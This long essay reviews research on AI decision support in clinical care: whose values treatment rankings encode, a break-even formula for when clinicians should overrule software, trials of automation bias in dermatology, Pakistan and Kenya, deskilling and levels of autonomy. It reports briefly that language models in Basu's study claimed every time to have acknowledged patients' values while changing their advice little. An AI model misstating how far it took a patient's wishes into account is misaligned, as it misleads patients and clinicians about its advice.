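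Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether patients more often end up with treatments that don't fit their values when doctors use a ranking. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes proposed a way to answer it. They separate decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision based on one's own values, from practical autonomy, the ability to act on that decision. The way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, for instance if a red label stopped a patient from considering an option. Practical autonomy might be affected by the way Watson produced its knowledge.

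To estimate the effect, Debrabander and Mertes borrowed value-congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids. Researchers ask patients what matters to them and check whether the treatment they choose fits their answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients care most about living longer and 40 care most about the quality of their remaining time. If all 100 follow a ranking based on survival, only 60 get a treatment that fits. A hospital could compare that figure with the result when doctors don't see the ranking. Researchers would need to ask about values before patients hear the recommendation, because some patients might otherwise adopt goals that match it.

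Debrabander and Mertes also connect value-flexibility to value-sensitive design, an established approach in which designers clarify the values at stake, study the people affected and then adapt the technology. Value-congruence provides the second step, the study of the people affected.

Most research on Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 such studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* and found agreement rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. The studies often defined agreement loosely. An Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients reported 93% agreement, but in a third of those cases the doctors' choice was only in Watson's "for consideration" group. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that agreement with experts can never show that a program is better than they are. It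 also doesn't show whether the doctors had asked what the patient wanted.

In a Chinese study of drug treatment after breast surgery, patients' refusals accounted for 28% of the cases in which Watson and the doctors differed. Most of these refusals occurred because insurance would not pay for the recommended drug. Several studies found that Watson and doctors agreed less often on treatment for older patients. Doctors may have given more weight to side effects in frail people, though the lower agreement rates can't establish that.

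*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reported that IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. IBM then agreed to sell its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The business now trades as Merative. Fierce Healthcare's *Watson Health, under new investment firm ownership, is reborn as Merative* lists six product lines from its launch, none of which is Watson for Oncology.

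### Values in language models

Researchers now test general-purpose language models for recommending cancer treatments, and Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared the models' recommendations with those of specialist teams. Watson's makers named an outcome for its treatment rankings, but a language model can recommend a treatment without a stated goal, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its answers.

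Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, did this with 50 clinical dilemmas. Each had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The researchers scored each option on four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option got +1 if it promoted a principle, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it violated it. For each principle, they subtracted one option's score from the other's. They then calculated how strongly each difference predicted a model's choices:

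log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*A × ΔA + *w*B × ΔB + *w*N × ΔN + *w*J × ΔJ

Here Δ is the difference in scores and *w* is the weight that best fits the choices. A large *w*A means the model usually picked the option that respected the patient's wishes, even when that option scored somewhat lower on the other principles.

Chandak and colleagues presented 50 cases to 25 physicians once and to 12 models ten times each. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers were mostly consistent across repeats, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Most models' priorities still fell within the physicians' range.

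That range is only partly reassuring. Other physicians who rescored the options agreed with one another only 59% of the time, so the inferred priorities depend on debatable labels. The comparison group also consisted of doctors, whose values may differ from their patients' values. Consistent recommendations have an advantage, because a patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But if two hospitals use the same model, a patient who goes to the second for another opinion may get a recommendation based on the same priorities.

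Models can also differ in how aggressive their recommendations are by default. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, based on records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. When the case included no patient preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A hospital that switched suppliers might therefore unintentionally change how readily its software recommends intervention.

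A group of experts had already proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels, to disclose such tendencies. Basu's results suggest that one score per model would be too crude, because GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case. The experiment shows how someone might fill in a label, but it used only two cases and self-assigned ratings, so it is too limited to supply the scores.

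### Does the patient need reasons as well?

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that even if a hospital knows which goal its software pursues and can match it to the patient's, this is not enough, because the patient is entitled to understand why a treatment fits her values.

In a thought experiment, a patient called Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option. But his algorithm, which maximises quality-adjusted life-years, recommends palliative care, and he can't tell her why. Studies show that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement, so Bob recommends palliative care.

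The algorithm seems to have the wrong goal, since Alice wants to reach a particular date. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that changing the goal would not settle what Bob should do. An algorithm that maximised survival might also recommend palliative care if chemotherapy was unlikely to keep Alice alive until the birth. The existing algorithm might even be right by her own standards if chemotherapy would cause pain so severe that she would change her mind. Bob can't tell these possibilities apart. He may be wrong either way if he follows the algorithm whenever its goal matches the patient's and rejects it whenever it doesn't, but he gains nothing from it if he ignores it.

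Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a doctor can be authoritarian even when he recommends the right option. In a variation on the case, a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years picks the option that suits her and tells her to trust him. She has good reason to believe him, but in their view he has still taken charge of a decision about her body without engaging her judgement. The example is less convincing if she asked him to choose, since delegating a decision can be an exercise of autonomy. It is most convincing as a criticism of a doctor who never offers his reasons.

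Making the algorithm more transparent may not solve the problem. Muralidharan and colleagues describe another patient, Hal, whose algorithm also recommends palliative care. A second program shows that the recommendation depended heavily on Hal playing badminton, which happened to correlate with palliative care in the training data. Palliative care is right for Hal, but the explanation looks absurd, so he may reject the advice and choose chemotherapy that makes him worse off. It would have helped him more to hear that chemotherapy could give him six more months but also cause nausea, mouth sores and a poor appetite. Hal loves food and would not want to spend his last months like that.

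Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose Justifiable AI, which so far is only an idea. One program would make the recommendation. Another, probably a language model, would produce one or more arguments for it and state which values a patient would need to hold to accept them. The doctor would check the medical claims and the patient would check the values. In Alice's case, the argument against chemotherapy might be that it offers only six more months of life and moderately reduces her quality of life. Alice could answer that she wants those six months, and she and Bob would then choose chemotherapy.

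The arguments would not have to reflect how the first program reached its recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people can oppose slavery for bad reasons without weakening the good reasons for opposing it. Their defense is fair when the patient and doctor can assess the good reasons themselves. But they consult software partly because they can't assess everything, and a fluent program could produce a respectable argument for almost any treatment. The badminton finding would then be a useful warning that the recommendation might be unreliable for Hal. Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the algorithm is reliable about the facts. A hospital would have to establish that reliability, and an accurate account of how the algorithm works could help.

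### The case for putting accuracy first

Other philosophers, including Alex John London in 2019, consider explanation less important than evidence that a tool works. Durán and Jongsma argued in an article that a reliable algorithm can deserve trust even if nobody can follow its workings, and they answered the article's critics in *Response to our reviewers*. Demanding an explanation could harm patients if the models people can understand are less accurate, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that they are.

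This view is persuasive about predictions. If an opaque program's survival forecasts have proved accurate for thousands of similar patients, a patient has good reason to rely on them. It is less clear what would make a ranking of treatments accurate. Di Nucci and colleagues note that researchers can test a diagnostic program on cases with known answers, but have no comparable "gold standard" for the best cancer treatment, partly because trials don't cover every kind of patient. Even if perfect trials confirmed that treatment A gives 24 months of survival and B gives 18, whether A is better would still depend on the goal of treatment.

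A hospital could therefore use software that predicts the results of each treatment without ranking them, as Lawton and colleagues recommended for diabetes. Muralidharan and colleagues respond that ranking programs are already in use and will probably spread, citing Watson for Oncology, which IBM had shelved more than three years earlier. They may be right about what companies will sell, but that gives a hospital no reason to buy a ranking program. They also suggest that purely factual outputs may need to be justified, but do not work out to whom or how.

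Predictions alone would have helped Alice a great deal. Suppose Bob could tell her that she had a 60% chance of living until the birth with chemotherapy and a 25% chance without it, and describe the likely side effects. She could then work out her own reasons for accepting or refusing chemotherapy, even if nobody could explain how the program arrived at the percentages. The remaining value judgement would be which outcomes to predict, since a program that left out incontinence would not have helped the bus driver.

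### Algorithmic paternalism and value-flexible design

*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic paternalism" for the ways AI systems can reproduce traditional forms of paternalism, for example when people who rely on an algorithm's recommendations give up control of their decisions. This is broader than overruling a preference that someone has expressed. The term needs some care, because the opinion about what is good for a patient belongs to the people who chose the program's goal, not to the program itself. Clinicians can pass that opinion on without noticing.

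Hofmann lists three things that autonomy requires, each of which AI can strengthen or weaken. People need to understand their situation, and false or opaque outputs make that harder. They need to be competent to decide, and they may lose that skill if they stop practising it. They also need to choose voluntarily, and the order, emphasis and default settings on a screen can steer them without their knowledge. Hofmann collected examples and arguments from the literature and did not measure how often these effects occur in clinics.

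Value-flexible design removes one source of the problem by not imposing a single goal on everyone. But the software then needs to know what the patient values, and Muralidharan and colleagues think this creates a dilemma. A questionnaire that covered every relevant preference would be too long to use, while a short, standard one would miss what is unusual about a particular patient, such as a granddaughter due in six months. Preferences also change. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may feel differently on learning that her daughter is pregnant.

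The people who write the questionnaire can also influence the result. In the example of treatments A and B, a form that asked only about quality of life would favour B. A patient who wanted to be alive at 20 months could not record that preference, although A gives him the better chance. Default settings can also affect the ranking. If patients set the quality weights with sliders that start at 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, B ranks first for a patient who leaves them alone. If A's slider starts at 0.65 instead, A ranks first. He might believe that the ranking reflected his values when it reflected a slider's starting position. He could hardly question it if nobody had told him that software was involved, which is one reason why disclosure matters.

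Instead of using sliders, patients could describe their wishes to a language model in their own words, but its recommendation might not change much. Basu added patient preferences to the two cases, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. On average, the models changed the aggressiveness of their recommendations by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. When a preference should have moved the advice in a particular direction, it did so 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Yet every model reported every time that it had acknowledged the patient's values.

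Some of those small changes may have been appropriate, since a patient with chest discomfort may need much the same care whatever they prefer. But one could not tell from the models' assurances how much the advice had changed. Basu also tried six ways of instructing GPT-5.2 to respond better, using only the heart case. Telling it to list the patient's values first did not help, and telling it to score each treatment against those values produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Newer models may do better, and hospitals can check by entering the same case with opposite preferences and comparing the recommendations.

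Value-flexible design therefore moves some of the paternalism into the questions, but questions are easier to inspect than a goal hidden in a ranking. A program could also ask fewer questions by showing what would change the result instead of collecting every preference in advance. For treatments A and B, it might tell the patient that A gives more quality-adjusted time only if a month on A is worth at least three-quarters of a month on B to him. It might also tell him that A gives him the better chance of reaching any particular date. He would then have a reason for each option and a specific question to think about. This is similar to what Muralidharan and colleagues want from Justifiable AI, except that the reasons would come directly from the calculation.

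Many patients would not know the answer straight away, which is why the doctor helps them find it in the Emanuels' interpretive model. A form completed in the waiting room may record only a first guess. The bus driver might not realise how much incontinence would bother him until his urologist asked about his shifts. He would need to be able to change his answers during the consultation and see whether surgery still ranked first.

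## Does a clinician's power to overrule the software protect patients?

The bus driver's urologist was free to reject the software's ranking. There are moral reasons for giving her that power, but hospitals and regulators value it mostly as a safety measure, and researchers can test whether it protects patients.

### The break-even point

The simple test given earlier weighed the errors that clinicians catch against the good advice they reject. It assumed that a clinician who spots an error then chooses correctly. Clinicians don't always do so, and a more realistic version needs four numbers, for which the letters start afresh:

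- *p* is the probability that the software's advice is right.
- *f* is the share of right advice that clinicians overrule.
- *h* is the share of wrong advice that clinicians overrule.
- *c* is the probability that their replacement for wrong advice is right.

Without review, patients get the right decision in a share *p* of cases. With review, they get it if the advice was right and the clinician left it alone, or if the advice was wrong and the clinician found something right to replace it. That adds up to *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*hc*. Subtracting *p* gives the condition under which review helps:

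(1 − *p*) × *h* × *c* > *p* × *f*

Suppose clinicians overrule half of all wrong advice and find the right alternative 80% of the time. If the software is right in 70 cases out of 100, they rescue 30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12 patients. That gain disappears if they also overrule 12 of the 70 right recommendations, or about 17%. If the software is right in 90 cases, they rescue only four patients, and wrongly overruling four of the 90 right recommendations, or 4.4%, cancels the gain. A doctor who rejects one good recommendation in ten would therefore improve results with the 70%-accurate software but worsen them with the 90%-accurate software.

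The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, so overruling right advice always produces a wrong decision. That suits a diagnosis better than a choice between surgery and radiotherapy, where the answer depends on what the patient wants. The formula also assumes that review takes no time away from other patients, and that *f* and *h* stay the same as the software improves. Both rates probably change, because doctors may trust a better program more, which would lower both, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

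Like the simple test, the formula counts all mistakes as equally harmful, and this assumption matters most. If each error that clinicians correct would have done ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the break-even rate for the better program rises from 4.4% to 44%.

Clinicians can over-rely on the software by following wrong advice, which lowers *h*, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice, which raises *f*. Most warnings about clinical AI concern automation bias, which leads to over-reliance. But a warning that makes clinicians suspicious of everything the software recommends will raise *f* as well as *h*, and if the program is accurate, the rise in *f* can easily do more harm than the rise in *h* does good.

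### A test with dermatologists

Few studies report enough detail to fill in the formula, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) do in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own answer.

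The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. But the published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher if they had accepted all of them.

| Physician's final answer | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

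The physicians corrected 31 decisions that CORA had got wrong and introduced errors into 67 that it had got right. They departed from CORA's correct advice in 10.4% of the 644 cases where it was right. At a rate of 4.8% (31 of 644), they would have introduced as many errors as they corrected.

When participants started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they failed to switch to it in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The two failure rates are almost the same, but CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so under-reliance led to many more wrong answers than over-reliance did.

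This test was hard on the physicians in some ways. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. They never told the physicians whether a recommendation had been right, so the physicians couldn't learn how far to trust CORA. And an exam question has no patient who might mention something missing from CORA's information. The result does show that a group of specialists can improve with software and still do worse than the software alone, but it gives no reason to take the veto away from a dermatologist in a clinic.

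### What wrong advice does to doctors

A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences has run a series of randomised trials with physicians who had taken a course on using AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the model averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without it. The two groups took about the same time per case.

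That is a very large benefit from access to the software, but the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. Relying too little on the model may explain part of the gap, and the questions the physicians chose to ask may also explain part of it.

The researchers in that trial did not alter the model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers planted errors. They gave 44 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis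 was right 90.5% of the time in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They did not have to look at the recommendations, but according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in each group chose to do so.

Half of the recommendations given to the flawed group were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital should tolerate. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, wrong advice lowered the score on each by about 28 points. A program that was wrong in one of every ten cases would then lower the average doctor's score by about 3 points, far less than the gain from access in the 60-physician trial. The trial with the flawed group had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice but not with no advice.

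A lower score also does not always prove automation bias, because some physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis after reading flawed advice would have got it wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the software's wrong answer. The 17 reversals out of 48 among the dermatology physicians meet this standard, and they suggest that automation bias is common but well short of blind obedience.

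### The Kenyan trial

All of these results come from written cases. The best evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. As an officer fills in the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officer can accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

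In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. This covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

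Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely reason is that the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups ended up spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the software, such as sicker patients, the group with more patients there will look worse. Two invented clinics show how far this can go:

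| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y, healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse in the total, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted figure is the fairer estimate because it allows for differences between clinics and between individual officers. A separate analysis by clinic favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

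The adjusted estimate of about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is still uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure restates the odds ratio of 0.77, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

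Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Its results make a benefit that large unlikely but leave a smaller one possible. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His co-author Alastair Denniston explained in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning by the clinician may change few outcomes.

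The trial found no sign that AI Consult caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the software. The numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

AI Consult did improve the officers' notes. The physicians on the panel assessed notes from 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This may reflect better thinking, but the software commented on the notes and officers could copy parts of its suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure.

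The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

Faults in the advice explain little of this. Officers did not fully follow 805 alerts, but the panel had rated only 82 of the 1,000 as neutral or worse. Some officers may have had good reasons that they never typed, such as a patient being unable to afford a test, and a panel working from records will tend to miss these. But such unrecorded reasons are unlikely to account for most of the 716 unjustified responses.

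The alerts show how officers used their freedom to disagree, but the trial doesn't show whether that freedom protected patients overall. Testing that would have required a third group in which the software's advice took effect without review, and few ethics committees would have allowed one.

An earlier study at Penda seems more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Physicians who rated a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The study was a quality-improvement project, not a registered clinical trial, although Penda did randomly assign officers to the two groups within each clinic. The tool was almost identical to the one in the later trial.

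Both studies found better notes, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said on a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for that study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

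Penda also worked much harder in 2025 to get officers to use the advice. In the first month, officers who could see red alerts left them unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues who couldn't. Managers then coached officers individually, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell substantially. The later trial added no such incentives.

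Coaching of this kind lowers *f*, but it could also lower *h*. An officer whose manager tracks unresolved alerts has a reason to obey wrong alerts too, as does the urologist whose head of department reviews her overrides. Penda's approach makes sense only while nearly all the alerts are correct.

Over-reliance occurs in the same clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and officers at least partly adopted those recommendations in 67 of them (58%). The researchers estimated that officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

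Inertia is a more likely explanation than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls. In most, the software had failed to object to something harmful that the officer had already written, rather than proposing something dangerous itself. An officer "adopts" that kind of bad advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. Busy people tend to leave things as they are, which would produce both over-reliance and under-reliance even if nobody had a settled attitude to the software.

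Sometimes a clinician protects a patient by following the software's advice rather than overruling it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the software prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

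### Are people and software better together?

Many advocates of clinical AI expect a clinician using the software to perform better than either would alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* attributes this to the software's pattern recognition complementing the clinician's understanding of the whole situation. The evidence that the combination outperforms the clinician alone differs from the evidence that it outperforms the software alone.

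Clinicians with AI usually do better than clinicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites a synthesis by Wang and colleagues that found improvements, on average, in several diagnostic measures. The effects varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of cancer imaging. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of people without cancer instead of 82%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

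Clinicians with AI outperform the AI alone much less often. The two randomised trials from *AI Consilium* mentioned earlier showed no clear advantage over the AI alone, and the studies of dermatology and Pakistani physicians suggest the same. In one of the two trials, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians did, however, perform better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or second opinion.

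In the broadest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments covering far more than medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI. It tended to hurt when the AI was better, as the break-even formula predicts for a high *p*. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising.

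One medical example fits that last finding. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the ratings were high for AI drafts that a physician had revised, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. The study was done at one hospital and used invented scenarios. The difference between editing and approving could also matter, because a physician who edits can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, whereas one who has only a veto must accept or reject the whole recommendation.

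Most of these studies used questions with a known answer, so they provide little evidence about how well a treatment choice fits the patient's values.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician who overrules the software needs to know enough to see that it is wrong. If clinicians lose that ability by relying on the software, *h* and *c* will fall over the years, and a three-month trial will overestimate how well review protects patients in the long run.

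The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. It looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

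The drop is consistent with deskilling, but the study can't establish the cause. It compared two periods with different patients and had no comparison group of centres that had never adopted AI. Busier clinics or healthier patients could also have lowered the rate. The doctors were experienced, so the study can't show what happens to trainees who learn with the software from the start and may never acquire the skill. Still, a drop of six percentage points within months is large enough that hospitals should check for it in their own figures.

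Agweyu and colleagues cite this study in warning that officers' skills could erode too. The earlier Penda study offers some evidence of the opposite. The share of visits in which an officer's first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over about eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that officers learned from the alerts and stopped making the mistakes. They may also have learned how to write notes that the software wouldn't flag. Clinicians do seem more likely to learn from a tool that flags problems after they have made a decision than from one that gives them the answer first, but these two studies can't show whether that's true because they differ in almost every other way.

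### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Official bodies recommend training more often than any other remedy. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course, yet they still did considerably worse when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

Explanations of the AI's advice have done poorly at helping clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree with the suggested diagnosis more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

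Citations can also help or mislead physicians. When the dermatology physicians thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, against 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where CORA appeared to have support, compared with 23 of 25 where it did not. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. The pattern is still worrying because hospitals often treat citations as a safeguard. A passage can be about the right disease without supporting the answer, and physicians with the text in front of them did not always notice.

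*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, so giving clinicians more time may not reduce it. The effect may depend on the task.

A more promising approach is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for the particular recommendation. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the assessments of three language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

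The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The second is also more than a nudge because it is effectively a second opinion from other software, and it would fail if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so the 7.6 points could hide some extra under-reliance. A hospital would also want to know whether the colours still hold doctors' attention after a thousand patients, not just after six.

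Penda's experience suggests that practical details matter as much as psychology. Its staff first considered having the software check a visit only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. But by then the officer had often explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back, so they moved the checks earlier. Officers ignored red alerts when there were too many, so Penda raised the threshold for alerts about some gaps in the notes. It also had to speed up the software, because advice that arrived late was useless. Penda made these changes while developing the tool and did not test them separately.

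A different response is to stop asking doctors to review everything. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports a proposal from researchers including Pranav Rajpurkar, who described radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". In one version, the radiologist interprets the scan and the software drafts the report. In another, the hospital sorts the cases: software handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both handle the rest.

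To choose between these arrangements, a hospital would need its own values for the four variables in the formula. In the 2025 study, Penda ran AI Consult silently for the officers who had no access to it and recorded the advice it would have given. A hospital could start collecting its values by doing the same for a few months, waiting to see which diagnoses proved correct, and comparing the software's advice with its doctors' unaided decisions. It could then show doctors the advice and count how often they overruled it, rightly and wrongly, for each type of case.

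## Which clinical acts may software carry out without approval of each case?

If a hospital finds types of cases where human review does more harm than good, it could let the software act alone in those cases. It would first need to define "acting alone" more precisely, because "the human decides" no longer has a single meaning.

When software only ranks treatments, nothing happens until a clinician acts. Newer systems can also prepare orders, message patients and start a chain of further steps. A physician interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected such software to "organize the entire workflow" behind the scenes. Suppose the hospital's software had drafted the bus driver's referral to a surgeon, reserved an operating slot and texted him the date before the urologist opened his record. She would still decide in the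 sense that she could cancel everything, but surgery would go ahead unless she did, and cancelling would mean explaining the change to a man who had already arranged time off work.

### Five levels of software autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples here follow one patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
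|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Charts her blood pressure and kidney results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Drafts the new prescription for a doctor to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval of the case | Renews her tablets at the same dose |
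| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts to changes | Adjusts the dose each month as her readings change |

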